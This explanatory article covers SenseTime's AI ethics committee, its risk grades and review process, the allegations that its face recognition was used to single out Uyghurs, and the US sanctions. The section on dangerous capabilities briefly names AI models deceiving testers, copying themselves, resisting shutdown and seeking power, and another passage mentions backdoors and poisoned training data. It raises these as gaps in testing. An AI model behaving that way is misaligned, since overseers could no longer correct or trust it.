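# SenseTime's AI Ethics and Governance Committee

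## The company, the committee and its principles

SenseTime (商汤科技) is a Chinese artificial intelligence company with head offices in Shanghai and Hong Kong. It became known for its facial recognition software. Since January 2020 it has had an internal AI Ethics and Governance Committee (人工智能伦理与治理委员会), which sets the company's ethical principles and checks its products against them. The committee grades products by risk and, according to SenseTime, can reject a proposal, halt a project or withdraw a product already on sale.

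### The business

SenseTime was founded at the end of 2014 and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since 30 December 2021, according to its *商汤科技AI伦理与治理宣传手册* (2025), a public handbook on the committee's work. SenseTime's *AI 可持续发展白皮书暨智能产业生态联盟倡议书* (2020), a white paper on sustainable AI, describes some of the company's earlier business, including gates that let several hundred thousand residents of housing estates across Sichuan enter without a card, and 58 security systems at Beijing's Daxing airport that match a traveller's face to an identity document and a ticket. SenseTime was also close to the state. The Ministry of Science and Technology chose it in 2018 to build a national open platform for machine vision, and it led the national working group on face-recognition standards.

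SenseTime now earns most of its revenue from generative AI. Its revenue rose by a third in 2025 to RMB5,014.6 million, and it lost RMB1,782.0 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Generative AI brought in 72.4% of the revenue, and computer vision, which includes face recognition, brought in about RMB1.1 billion, or some 22%, according to KrASIA's *SenseTime narrows losses in 2025 as generative AI drives growth*. Computer vision's share fell to about 17% in the first half of 2026, based on figures in SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. The company also sells computing power, and four outside developers of large AI models have used its infrastructure.

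SenseTime's computer vision sales grew in both periods, even as their share of total sales shrank. SenseTime (2026) cites the market research firm IDC as ranking the company first in China's vision AI market for the tenth year running. The ethics committee therefore still has to deal with face recognition, in a company that lost money every year from 2021 to 2025.

### The committee

SenseTime has given several reasons for founding the committee. In the 2020 white paper, it presented the committee as a response to the eight principles for "responsible AI" issued by a national expert committee on AI governance, and went through them one by one. *平衡发展的 AI 伦理观* (2021), SenseTime's second report on sustainable AI, added the commercial reason that ethics is the foundation of customers' trust. In a November 2022 report, SenseTime pointed to a different body, the national science and technology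 ethics committee. China's central authorities had issued a plan for that committee in July 2019 and set it up in October. SenseTime wrote that it formed its own committee to manage the risks of data, algorithms and applications, and to respond to national policy.

These reasons are compatible, and two of the three amount to following the Chinese government's lead. In October 2019, three months before the committee was founded, the US government put SenseTime on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. SenseTime does not mention this in any of the accounts. The dates alone do not show that the sanctions prompted the committee, and SenseTime says it was already collecting cases of good and bad AI practice during 2019.

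SenseTime (2021) said in a press release that the committee had six members: four senior managers and two external advisers, both academic experts in AI ethics. The company gave the same numbers in 2022. Zhang Wang (张望), a company vice-president, chairs the committee and is listed as chair in the reports for 2022 and 2023 and in the handbook of December 2025. SenseTime has named one other member, the co-founder Yang Fan (杨帆), in *“平衡发展”的人工智能治理白皮书* (2022), the committee's annual report for that year.

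The committee reports to the board of directors. Yang is an executive director, so if he is still a member, he also sits on the board that the committee reports to.

Any independence the committee has from management therefore depends on its two external members. Under rules SenseTime set in 2021, external members must fill at least a third of the seats, which two out of six exactly meets. They may hold no other post in the company and have no tie to it, or to other members, that could cloud their judgement. According to *AI Ethics and Governance*, SenseTime's current web page on the subject, either the board or at least two internal members nominate them, so management can propose the people who are supposed to check it. External members may come from universities, think tanks or other technology companies.

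The external members' powers are less clear. According to the 2021 report, their role is to offer independent opinions on major matters, such as the company's ethics strategy and the appointment or removal of expert advisers. This is weaker than a veto, and the four executives would outvote the two academics if the committee decides by simple majority. SenseTime has a committee charter and separate rules for external members, but its 2025 handbook gives only the title and a one-line description of each document.

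SenseTime does not name the committee's two external members, give their terms or pay, or reproduce any minutes in its white papers, its handbook or its current web page. Two professors, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, appear on the editorial boards at the head of the committee's annual reports, but calling them the external members would be a guess. Xue is an independent non-executive director of SenseTime and chairs the board's corporate governance committee, which would be hard to reconcile with the rule against holding another post. Ji directs a centre for computational law and AI ethics that SenseTime founded jointly with his university in 2021.

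It is also uncertain whether the membership has changed since 2022. In its 2025 handbook, SenseTime mentions executives as well as experts from industry and academia, but doesn't say how many members there are. The chair is the only member it documents as still serving.

Below the committee are a secretariat that handles daily business, an executive working group with staff from across the company, and a group of expert advisers. SenseTime's November 2022 report lists six duties for the committee: planning strategy, reviewing products, training staff, building outside partnerships, helping to write standards and doing joint research. Only product review could lose the company a sale. Several of the other duties involve working with outside organisations. In 2025, for instance, Zhang became joint leader of a national working group on AI governance standards. That year Zhang and the head of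 SenseTime's Asia-Pacific business also signed a cooperation agreement on AI ethics and education with Indonesian officials.

### Four sets of principles become three

The 2020 white paper contained four sets of principles, covering ethics in the narrow sense (obey the law, respect local morals, use AI for good ends), public benefit, industry conduct, and trustworthy research. The strictest rules were those on industry conduct. A company that collects biometric data should explain the purpose, obtain consent and offer an alternative to people who refuse. People should be able to see, correct and delete their data, and the company should not share or trade it. SenseTime addressed the principles to the whole industry and meant the white paper to launch an alliance of companies and universities.

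In 2021 it reduced the four sets to three principles, which it has kept since:

- **Human-centred.** Seek moral common ground between cultures, respect differences in countries' history and level of development, protect human rights and privacy, and apply technology without bias.
- **Controllable technology.** Humans develop AI, AI serves humans and stays under their control, and the humans who control it bear the ethical responsibility.
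- **Sustainable development.** Promote the lasting development of society, the economy, culture and the environment, and look for new ways to govern AI.

SenseTime's 2025 handbook traces these ideas back to 2017. The 2020 white paper included "human-centred" among its values but did not contain the three principles as a set, and SenseTime's 2022 white paper gave 2021 as the year the company settled on them.

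Most readers will take the second principle, "controllable", to mean that a person can stop the machine. SenseTime wrote in its 2021 report that the word refers even more to self-reliance in core technology, and it listed its work on adapting software to Chinese-made chips under this heading. Protecting its chip supply is an understandable aim for a company under US export controls, but it does nothing for the people SenseTime's cameras film. The clause on responsibility is also vague, because the 2021 report counts developers, users and regulators among the humans who may be responsible without explaining how to divide the blame when a customer misuses a product.

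SenseTime placed its three principles under an outlook it calls "balanced development" (平衡发展), which holds that governance and the growth of AI should advance together. The 2022 white paper compares them to a car's steering wheel and engine. In it, Xu Li, the chief executive, argued that governing AI too early may hold it back, while governing it too late may end in disaster and cost more. This is hard to dispute as a general statement, but the company's examples favour growth. In the 2021 report, it said that aspirin, first synthesised in 1897, saves millions of lives a year although nobody understood how it worked until 1971, and concluded that society should use helpful technology promptly and correct it along the way. The comparison suits a diagnostic tool better than a street camera, because passers-by, unlike patients taking aspirin, have not chosen to be scanned.

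### The right to development

SenseTime's boldest claim about rights also appears in the 2021 report, on the contents page, where the heading for the principle of sustainable development calls the right to development the greatest social responsibility and human right. The heading above the passage itself omits the words "and human right". SenseTime did not explain the difference.

SenseTime argues that development is an inalienable human right, citing the United Nations. It says China honoured that right by putting subsistence and development first, and points to 850 million people lifted out of poverty and 770 million in work. It adds that companies share the duty to develop, so spreading useful technology itself serves human rights.

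The UN Declaration on the Right to Development does call that right inalienable, but it also treats all human rights as indivisible, so it does not support ranking one as the greatest. SenseTime attributes the declaration to the Human Rights Council in 2019, but the General Assembly adopted it in 1986. At the 1993 Vienna conference, governments added that a lack of development does not justify curtailing other rights.

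Accounts that put individual rights first, such as the one behind the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, treat a right as a claim that each person holds against a government, and on many views against a company too. This claim limits what either may do for the general good. Suppose a city's face-recognition network reduces crime and brings in investment. Someone who starts from individual rights still asks whether the law permits the scanning, whether it is necessary, and whether the intrusion on each person is proportionate. Someone who ranks development highest can instead count the safety and investment as gains in human rights and weigh them against the loss of privacy.

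There is a serious case for the second view. Freedom of speech is of little use to a person who is starving, and poor countries have long complained that richer ones neglect economic rights. SenseTime also kept individual rights. Under its human-centred principle, it cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and promised to protect privacy and avoid discrimination. But its examples all show SenseTime products supporting rights. It said the right to education was supported by its school courses in AI, free movement by glasses that warn blind people of obstacles, and health by software that reads lung scans. None of the examples shows the company stopping a product because it threatened a right, which is the kind of case an ethics committee exists to handle.

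The claim about a greatest human right does not recur in the 2022 white paper or the 2025 handbook.

### From eight requirements to seven

In 2022 SenseTime turned the three principles into eight requirements for product design: respect human rights, do good, avoid bias, protect privacy, be reliable and controllable, be transparent and explainable, be verifiable, and be accountable. After ChatGPT's release, it drew up seven principles for generative AI, with new entries on false information and copyright. These appear in SenseTime's *日日新，思无邪* (2024), the committee's annual report for 2023. The 2025 handbook has seven design principles for AI in general: data quality, personal rights, intellectual property, reliability and control, transparency, traceable responsibility, and AI for good.

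| Subject | 2022 requirements | 2023 principles for generative AI | 2025 design principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | A requirement of its own | No entry | No entry; left to the human-centred principle |
| Bias | A requirement of its own | Part of the entry on ethics | Part of the entry on data quality |
| Privacy | Minimum collection; explicit consent for sensitive data, or a legal exception | Encryption and access control | Minimum collection; compliance with the law |
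| Copyright | No entry | An entry of its own | An entry of its own |
| Repeatable results | A requirement of its own | No entry | No entry |

Part of this is a sensible response to a changed business. A company needs a rule on copyright much more when it trains models on huge collections of text and images than when it sells door gates.

The treatment of people's rights also changed. The 2022 design list required designers to respect human rights by protecting basic rights such as freedom and dignity. By 2025 that wording had moved up into the human-centred principle, and an entry on personal rights had replaced it in the design list. The new entry covers a person's rights over their likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and personal information, as far as the law grants them. These rights are more precise than "human rights", which makes it easier for a reviewer to check a product against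 them, but they are also narrower. They leave out freedom of movement, assembly and belief, the freedoms that critics of face recognition most often fear for.

SenseTime's wording on consent became weaker between 2020 and 2025. In 2020 it wanted companies to offer an alternative to anyone who refused to give biometric data. In 2022 it asked for explicit consent to the use of sensitive personal information, unless the law provided otherwise. The 2025 design principle requires companies to collect no more data than they need and to obey the law, but does not mention consent. Chinese law may still require consent in some cases, but the principle adds nothing to that requirement.

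## How a product is reviewed

SenseTime's best argument for its committee is its review process. The company grades its AI products by ethical risk, checks them from the first proposal until after the sale, and can stop them along the way. It set up this process before Chinese law required it.

### Ahead of the law

By late 2021, according to that year's report, SenseTime was reviewing every proposal for a new product and had rejected 10% of them. It added the five risk grades in 2022, along with a group of reviewers and a network of contacts in the business teams.

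The government's rules came later, starting with general guidance on the ethics of science and technology, which China's central authorities issued in March 2022. Ten public bodies followed with trial measures on ethics review in September 2023, and measures specific to AI came in April 2026. The newsletter Geopolitechs translated the AI measures in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). Under these measures, companies whose AI research or development could raise ethical risks must set up an ethics committee and make sure it can work independently. A company without a capable committee can use an outside review centre.

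SenseTime was reviewing products about two years before the general measures and more than four years before the AI rules. The new rules set a quorum, a deadline and a route of appeal, none of which appear in SenseTime's latest account of its process, from December 2025. Under the general procedure, at least five committee members must attend a review, with backgrounds that include technology, ethics and law. If SenseTime's committee still has six members, nearly all of them would have to attend each of these reviews. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and an applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal.

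### The five grades

SenseTime defined the grades in its 2022 white paper. Three of them depend on how a product affects the safety of the final product, personal rights, market fairness, public safety and ecological safety.

| Grade | Name | Definition | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | No ethical risk | Contains no machine learning and no AI function | No list of items to document |
| E1 | Low risk | Has no obvious effect on the five | Review before release |
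| E2 | Medium risk | Has an indirect or potentially important effect on them | Review before release; further checks on some products after sale |
| E3 | High risk | Bears directly on them | Review before release; further checks on all products after sale |
| E4 | Prohibited | Goes against SenseTime's principles or breaks the law | The team changes or drops the design |

The scale from E1 to E3 mostly measures how direct an effect is, but not how severe it is or how many people feel it. A face-recognition lock on one office door and a face database of a whole city both directly affect personal rights, so both would be E3.

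E4 depends instead on whether a product conflicts with the law or with SenseTime's own principles. However much harm a product could do, it is rated no higher than E3 unless the reviewers find such a conflict. This makes the line between E3 and E4 the most important one in the system. Where no law applies, that line depends on how reviewers interpret three very broad principles.

SenseTime has also used the name "high-risk" for two different levels: E3 in 2022 and, in one passage of its 2025 handbook, E4. The later use is probably a slip, since the handbook elsewhere describes the scale as running from no risk to prohibited. But SenseTime also promises in the handbook to give high-risk products a full review, and an employee who took "high-risk" to mean E4 would misread that promise.

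### From ticket to follow-up

The handbook sets out the process in three stages. It divides the work between a "business side", the team that wants to launch the product, and an "ethics side".

At the proposal stage, the business team opens a ticket on the company's SOC platform (usually short for "security operations centre") and fills in the design section of a self-check list that covers the product's whole life cycle. Ethics reviewers use the answers to assign a grade. For grades E1 to E3, they also send the team a list of items to document during development. If a design gets an E4, it is prohibited and the team must change it or abandon it, so it can be resubmitted in a milder form.

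Before release, the team reopens the ticket and supplies the information on the list. The ethics reviewers then either clear the product or return it with comments. If they return it, the team must fix the problem or provide what is missing, then go through the review again.

After the sale, the ethics side checks all E3 products again. It also checks some E2 products, which it picks at random or because they need particular attention. The business team provides documents and helps arrange research with customers and users. If a product fails, the team has to correct it.

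This last stage is a strength because a company that reviewed products only once would miss problems that appear later. For example, a product can pass every test at launch and cause trouble a year afterward, when a customer connects it to a new database.

The review's weak point is that, at every stage, the ethics side relies largely on information from the business team, which wants the product to pass. In a press release, SenseTime (2022) mentioned a mechanism for reporting ethics incidents, which could provide a second source of information, but did not say who may report an incident.

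It is also unclear how much the committee itself decides. The handbook's flowchart has no step for referring a case to the committee or its external members. The "ethics side" is presumably the group of reviewers from 2022. They may well refer hard cases to the committee, but SenseTime has not published a rule for when they must.

In both the 2021 report and the 2022 white paper, SenseTime wrote that "we" can choose to reject a proposal, interrupt a project or take an existing product off the market. "We" refers to the company, and "can choose" does not oblige it to act. However, the team must change or drop E4 designs. SenseTime does not explain whether withdrawing a product that customers already have means ending sales, ending updates or switching the system off.

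### Thirty-six indicators

In 2021 SenseTime broke its three principles down into 11 second-level and 36 third-level indicators, which give reviewers more specific criteria to check a product against. Eight of the second-level indicators cover the same subjects as the eight design requirements of 2022, such as bias, privacy and human rights. The other three are data governance, legal compliance and sustainable development.

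The third level consists of more practical indicators. For privacy, SenseTime lists full information, explicit consent, minimal processing, necessary processing, security measures and permission management. For bias, it asks whether the data represent the population and whether the product meets the needs of special groups. Other indicators include an emergency procedure, a way to stop the system, and a clear division of responsibility.

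This is a sensible checklist, and more detailed than many statements of AI principles. But SenseTime has published only the names of the 36 indicators, without a pass mark or a weight for any of them. It also does not explain how they relate to the E grades, so readers cannot tell whether failing on explicit consent makes a product E4 or whether good marks elsewhere can make up for it.

The 2021 report also contains a model for managing risk. Reviewers identify assets, threats, weaknesses, existing controls and consequences. They estimate how likely and serious each risk is, then reduce, accept, avoid or transfer it. The sequence closely follows ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard for information security.

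That standard was a natural choice for a software company, but it fits ethics imperfectly. It is designed to help an organisation protect its own information, whereas the people an AI product may harm are often outsiders. For example, SenseTime can transfer a risk by using a contract to pass legal liability to a customer, but this does not help a person whom the system wrongly identifies.

### Separate checks on data and algorithms

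The E grades deal mainly with how people apply a product. A separate data security and personal information committee at SenseTime assesses any product that collects, stores, transmits or processes personal information. An algorithm safety group classifies algorithms by, among other things, the type of data, the number of users and how strongly they influence users' behaviour. According to the 2022 white paper, the E grade is another factor. The group then checks the algorithms for design flaws, software defects and security problems.

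Much of the testing is technical. In 2021 SenseTime had 87 methods for measuring accuracy and 1,279 test datasets, covering 108 types of algorithm. A separate platform attacks the company's models, for example by altering images to fool them or looking for hidden backdoors. If a model fails, engineers can repair it or add a filter that blocks suspicious inputs.

These tests can show whether a product works, but not whether anyone should use it. Accuracy matters a great deal when a false match could lead to an arrest, but a more accurate face search also makes it easier to find someone who has every right to be left alone.

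The data review has a different gap because it starts by relying on the customer's word about consent. SenseTime requires customers to confirm that they obtained their data lawfully and that end users agreed to the stated purpose. It says it also monitors data work with third parties and audits its own compliance every year.

### An illustration: a chess robot and a city camera network

The following example uses two products, and its grades are illustrative, not SenseTime's. The first is a real home robot that SenseTime launched in August 2022. It plays Chinese chess using a camera and a mechanical arm, and was the only case study of ethical design in SenseTime's white paper that year. The case study praises the robot for getting children away from screens, but does not give its grade or any findings from its review. The second is an imaginary camera network that lets a city employee upload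 a photograph of a face and search for it in street footage.

Both products use machine learning, so neither can be E0. The robot is hard to grade because the published criteria do not settle whether it is E1, E2 or E3. Its arm moves close to a child's hands, so on a literal reading it bears directly on product safety, which would make it E3. If the arm is too weak to hurt anyone and the camera sees only the board, a reviewer could fairly call the effect "not obvious" and choose E1. E2 is a reasonable compromise.

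The camera network directly affects personal rights and public safety, so it has to be at least E3, and it could be E4.

The indicator on explicit consent points towards a ban, because people walking down a street cannot realistically give it. However, the 2022 design requirements allow a legal exception to consent, and China's Personal Information Protection Law permits identification equipment in public places where public security requires it. If the city meets the law's conditions, the only remaining ground for E4 is a conflict with SenseTime's principles. Reviewers may disagree about whether there is one, because the principles support viewing the product either as a threat to privacy or as a tool for finding missing children.

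If the network also sorted faces by ethnic group, the indicators on bias would give a reviewer good grounds for rating it E4. The team could then remove that function and resubmit the rest as E3. A design review is well suited to catching this kind of problem.

SenseTime has not published the questions its reviewers ask before a product is released. For the robot, they would presumably ask how hard the arm can push, whether it stops when a hand gets in the way, and what the camera stores. For the network, they would probably ask about error rates for different groups, who can run a search, and whether the system logs each search.

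The earlier judgement about the robot determines whether a follow-up is due after the sale. At E1 none is due, at E2 one is due only if the robot is selected, and at E3 one is always due. A parent who owns the robot can at least complain, and a survey of users would pick up the complaint.

The camera network is an E3 product, so it always gets a follow-up. But its customer is the city and its users are city employees, so research with customers and users could miss the people in the footage. If the city refused to show how it used the search function, the reviewers would have little evidence to assess, and the flowchart has no step for that.

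A face-recognition product is much easier to review when people can choose whether to use it. For example, SenseTime supplies the technology for ticket gates on the Chengdu metro, where passengers can turn on entry by face in an app or leave it off.

The camera network might not need review by anyone outside the company either. According to China Electronics News, the 2026 measures require outside experts to re-examine three kinds of project: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise or steer public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems in settings with safety or health risks. A search tool that leaves the decision to a human operator does not clearly belong to any of these categories.

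### What generative AI added

SenseTime introduced the grades when it mostly sold products with a fixed task. A large language model can write a poem, a contract or a fraudulent email, which makes its risks much harder to list in advance. SenseTime acknowledged this in its white paper on large models, the annual report for 2023, and pointed out that a flaw in one base model spreads to every application built on it.

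The paper opens with a letter in which Tian Feng, head of SenseTime's research institute for the AI industry, proposes "alignment in three dimensions". In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to do what people intend. Tian's first dimension, between humans and machines, is close to this, and means that AI should follow its users' intentions as well as human values, social norms and the law. For the second, between humans, Tian calls for shared values across cultures. The third is that people and technology should respect the environment.

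Engineers can act only on the first dimension. Tian suggests looking for bias in data and applications, using internal checklists, and correcting models by training them on human feedback. The other two dimensions are hopes for international politics and environmental policy, and no product review could test a chatbot against them.

The tests in the paper are more concrete. For its chatbot SenseChat, SenseTime had human raters judge the quality of answers and looked for factual and logical errors. It reworded questions to see whether answers stayed consistent. It also used leading prompts to draw out private information and politically or ethically sensitive responses. For its image generator, it entered prompts from the training data to see whether the model reproduced the original pictures. SenseTime reported that its models handled risks well compared with major rivals, but it shares detailed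 results only with selected recipients.

SenseTime grouped many of its tools under the name SenseTrust. These tools remove personal details from data, look for poisoned training examples, test models for bias and weaknesses, and detect deepfakes. More than ten banks use the deepfake detection. The tools also add invisible watermarks to generated content, and SenseTime says these watermarks can still be read more than 99% of the time after cropping or compression. The tools give reviewers better evidence, but someone still has to decide how bad a result must be to stop a release.

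SenseTime also has internal rules on large-model safety. According to the handbook, they come with a review template and set red lines for data compliance and content safety. The company has not published these red lines.

Outside experts may not add much here either. A chatbot that can influence public opinion could fall under the re-examination rule, but the Chinese text of the 2026 measures allows an exemption for generative AI services that the government already regulates through registration or approval, if that process includes an ethics check.

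### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

Almost all of these checks concern content, privacy, bias, copyright and ordinary security. SenseTime does not describe any test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. It also does not describe any test for loss of control, such as a model deceiving its testers, copying itself or resisting shutdown.

SenseTime's 2021 risk model lists "capability overflow", "spread of violence" and "species replacement" among the social risks of AI, but only as labels in a diagram, without definitions or tests. The indicators on stopping a system and handling emergencies are more useful, although they suit a jammed robot arm better than a model that evades its operators' control.

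In the 2023 paper, SenseTime noted that chatbots could help hackers and fraudsters. It also discussed the open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. It advised concentrating on "real risks", meaning problems that had already occurred or that people had observed. That priority was defensible in mid-2023, when fraud and data leaks were causing harm and SenseTime was still testing its models with invited users. But it could overlook dangerous capabilities, which are best found before anyone has used them.

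The position is harder to defend now. In November 2025, China Daily (2025) reported on a national AI safety framework that warned of systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and seeking power. SenseTime published its handbook the next month. The handbook's chapter on future challenges covers opaque models, misuse, privacy and the lack of good tests for false information, but it does not mention loss of control. It also discusses how hard it is for a model in a field such as medicine or finance to satisfy both general social ethics and the field's professional ethics.

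The E grades could cover some of these risks. A model that helps attackers directly affects public safety, so it would be at least E3. But reviewers would need a test to discover that ability, and they might need to run it early, because a model can acquire a dangerous ability during training, before a team proposes a product and SenseTime's process begins.

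## The surveillance allegations and the US sanctions

In April 2019, nine months before SenseTime set up its ethics committee, the New York Times reported that Chinese police were using face recognition to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whose homeland is the Xinjiang region. The newspaper named SenseTime among the companies behind the software. The authorities in Xinjiang were then holding up to a million members of Muslim minorities in internment camps, according to estimates cited by a UN panel and reported by Hong Kong Free Press (2019). The US government has since put SenseTime on three lists.

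### Face recognition aimed at Uyghurs

The Times article *One month, 500,000 face scans* (Mozur, 2019) described systems that looked for Uyghurs by their appearance and recorded their movements. Police used them far from Xinjiang, in wealthy eastern cities such as Hangzhou and Wenzhou. In the central city of Sanmenxia, police screened residents 500,000 times in one month to see whether they were Uyghur.

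Mozur drew on police documents and anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the systems. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since 2018, according to a summary of the article in The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019). Police in Shaanxi province wanted a camera system that "should support facial recognition to identify Uyghur/non-Uyghur attributes".

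These tenders are strong evidence of demand, because the police wrote down what they wanted to buy. They are weaker evidence against SenseTime because they do not show which company won them, so readers have to rely on Mozur's other reporting to connect SenseTime with the software.

A SenseTime spokeswoman told the Times that the relevant teams were not aware of anyone using the company's technology for profiling. That may well have been true, but if so, SenseTime did not know in 2019 what some of its most sensitive customers might be doing with its products.

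### Business in Xinjiang

SenseTime also had a stake in Xinjiang's security industry through its 51% share of Tangli Technology, a joint venture with Leon Technology, a local security contractor. The Financial Times reported in April 2019 that SenseTime had sold its stake to Leon.

The sale shows that SenseTime could leave a business in Xinjiang, but selling a stake does not remove technology that a venture has already installed. The committee did not yet exist, so it had no part in the decision.

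SenseTime said in its 2021 prospectus that sales to customers in Xinjiang peaked at 0.6% of revenue in 2019 and that it had none there in the first half of 2021, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI group SenseTime postpones IPO following US sanctions*. It added that its earlier sales had complied with Chinese law.

The figures support SenseTime's claim that Xinjiang was never a large market for it. But they do not cover police in other provinces, where Mozur found the searches for Uyghurs, and they may leave out software that reached Xinjiang through a contractor based elsewhere. Compliance with Chinese law is also a limited defence, because the critics object to what the Chinese police were doing.

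### The Entity List

The US Commerce Department put SenseTime on the Entity List on 9 October 2019, along with seven other companies and 20 police bodies in Xinjiang. In *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the 28 organisations were implicated in human rights abuses during a campaign of repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It accused the police bodies of acting against US foreign policy interests and the companies of enabling such acts.

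The bureau gave the same grounds for all eight companies and published no evidence specific to SenseTime. Four of the other companies' entries include addresses in Xinjiang, while SenseTime's has only an address in Beijing.

To list a company, US officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it is involved in activities against US interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. They do not have to prove this publicly. The listing therefore shows that officials thought they had enough evidence, but outsiders cannot check that evidence. The responsible government committee can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

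The listing meant that suppliers needed a licence to provide the company with any item covered by US export rules. The US government refuses these licences by default, except for a narrow range of goods such as some protective equipment. The listing also led the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to begin reviewing a joint project with SenseTime, according to WorldECR (2019).

Fortune (2023) reported that the blacklisting had restricted SenseTime's access to capital and crucial US components, and that newer curbs on selling advanced AI chips to China had made matters worse. SenseTime has since turned to domestic suppliers. In its annual report for 2025, it said it was working with more than a dozen chip suppliers, including Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon. It is unclear how much of this shift is due to the Entity List, because the later chip curbs affect Chinese companies generally.

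### The investment ban and the share sale

On 10 December 2021, the US Treasury identified SenseTime as part of China's "military-industrial complex", a legal category that includes surveillance technology companies. The designation prohibits Americans from trading in the company's securities.

The Treasury gave more specific grounds than the Commerce Department had. It said in *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse* that a subsidiary, Shenzhen SenseTime, had developed face-recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. It also said the subsidiary had highlighted its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks in its patent applications.

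The patent applications are the strongest published evidence against SenseTime in any of the US notices, because the company wrote them itself. They suggest that its engineers worked on recognising Uyghurs and thought the method worth protecting. They don't show that SenseTime sold the function or that police used it. The Treasury also described a police computer system in Xinjiang that flags people as potential threats, some of whom the authorities then detain. It did not accuse SenseTime of supplying that system.

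SenseTime had already told Reuters in January 2021 that the references to Uyghurs in one such application were regrettable and that the application predated its ethics code, which it had begun to develop in mid-2019. If the Treasury relied on the same document, its evidence concerns work done before the committee existed.

The company's reply to the Treasury was less specific. SenseTime's *Company Statement* called the accusations unfounded, said the company had complied with the law in all material respects, and expressed regret at being caught in geopolitical tension. It did not mention the patent applications, but it cited an "AI Ethics Council" of internal and external experts, presumably the committee, which it said "ensures that our business strictly adheres to recognized ethical principles". Because SenseTime offered the committee as part of its answer to the allegations, it is fair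 to ask whether the committee could prevent the uses that critics describe.

SenseTime had planned to raise up to US$767 million in a Hong Kong share sale and to set the price on the day of the ban. The following Monday it postponed the sale and promised to refund the investors who had applied.

SenseTime tried the share sale again a week later, with a supplemental prospectus that excluded US investors. Two firms had left the group underwriting the sale. SenseTime reported that its cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before a sale opens, had agreed to spend about US$512 million, roughly two-thirds of the offer. Before the ban, they had committed up to US$450 million. Trading began on 30 December, 13 days later than planned.

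The ban thus delayed the sale by less than two weeks, although sanctions may have done SenseTime more harm before that. The 2019 sanctions had set back its first attempt to list. When it applied in 2021, it hoped to raise between US$1.5 billion and US$2 billion. It settled for less, and sanctions are only one possible reason.

### Which company is on which list

SenseTime has also argued that the first two measures restrict very little of its business, because each names only one company in the group.

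| Measure | Company named | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, 2019 | "Sense Time", at a Beijing address | Suppliers need a licence for items covered by US export rules |
| Treasury investment ban, 2021 | SenseTime Group Limited, a subsidiary | Americans may not trade in its securities |
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, 2026 | SenseTime Group, Inc., the parent | The Pentagon may not contract with it |

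SenseTime's American lawyers concluded that the Entity List covered only one subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2021). Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* called this a narrow interpretation. On the investment ban, the lawyers pointed out that SenseTime Group Limited has no publicly traded shares, and argued that Americans could still buy shares in the parent company, which is listed in Hong Kong.

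Both arguments are reasonable readings of the rules, but SenseTime did not fully rely on them. It applied export-control measures across the whole group and kept US investors out of the share sale. Entity List restrictions can also apply to sales to a sister company if the listed company is the end user. More importantly, SenseTime cannot answer the allegations about what the group's technology does by pointing to which subsidiary the US government named.

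This defence is harder to make against the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Defense Department added SenseTime in January 2025. SenseTime said the decision had "no factual basis" and no material impact on its global operations, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech companies Tencent, CATL and others protest US listings*. The department kept SenseTime on the list in June 2026 and named the parent company, according to the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026).

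The department gave different grounds for this listing. It said that SenseTime was indirectly affiliated with the commission that oversees China's state-owned companies, and that its affiliation with the industry ministry made it a contributor to the defence industry. The department did not mention Uyghurs, police sales or surveillance exports in SenseTime's entry, but it did cite links to Chinese security forces for two other companies on the list, NetPosa and SDIC Intelligence.

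The Pentagon has been unable to sign or renew contracts directly with companies on its 1260H list since 30 June 2026, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. The law firm WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains that the Pentagon also may not contract with companies that employ lobbyists who also work for listed firms. SenseTime probably loses little from the contract ban itself, as the Pentagon was never a likely customer.

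The Entity List and the investment ban have no expiry date, so both presumably still apply in December 2026. The investment ban could also widen. A new law requires the president to report every two years on whether companies on the Pentagon's list also belong on the Treasury's list, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). If the Treasury listed the parent company, SenseTime's argument about its subsidiary would no longer help American investors.

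SenseTime continues to sell visual search to cities. In its 2025 annual report, it said that SenseNova-MARS, a model that combines visual reasoning with image and text search, was already in commercial use in "city-level application scenarios". It did not name the cities or say whether police were among the users. This is not evidence of abuse, but it matters a great deal who the customers for this kind of product are.

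### Where a design review falls short

Of the two problems in the allegations, the committee is much better placed to deal with the function that labels faces as Uyghur, because it is part of a product's design and a review can catch it. If the committee had existed earlier and applied its principles strictly, it could have stopped the work described in the patent applications.

Critics can accept all this and still object that police do not need such a function to identify Uyghurs. Chinese identity cards record the holder's ethnicity. Police with an ordinary face-search system can match a passer-by to an identity record and read the ethnicity there, or they can load photographs of Uyghurs and set an alert for whenever one of them passes a camera. The software would contain nothing about ethnicity and could score very well on tests for bias, because the abuse would lie entirely in how the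 police used it.

A design review has difficulty identifying harmful sales because SenseTime's published criteria grade products, not individual sales. The same face-search system could be sold to an airport looking for lost children and to a police force tracking a minority, and a reviewer might grade it E3 in both cases. To distinguish the two sales, the company would have to examine what powers the buyer has, whom it intends to search for, and whether a court or anyone else can stop it.

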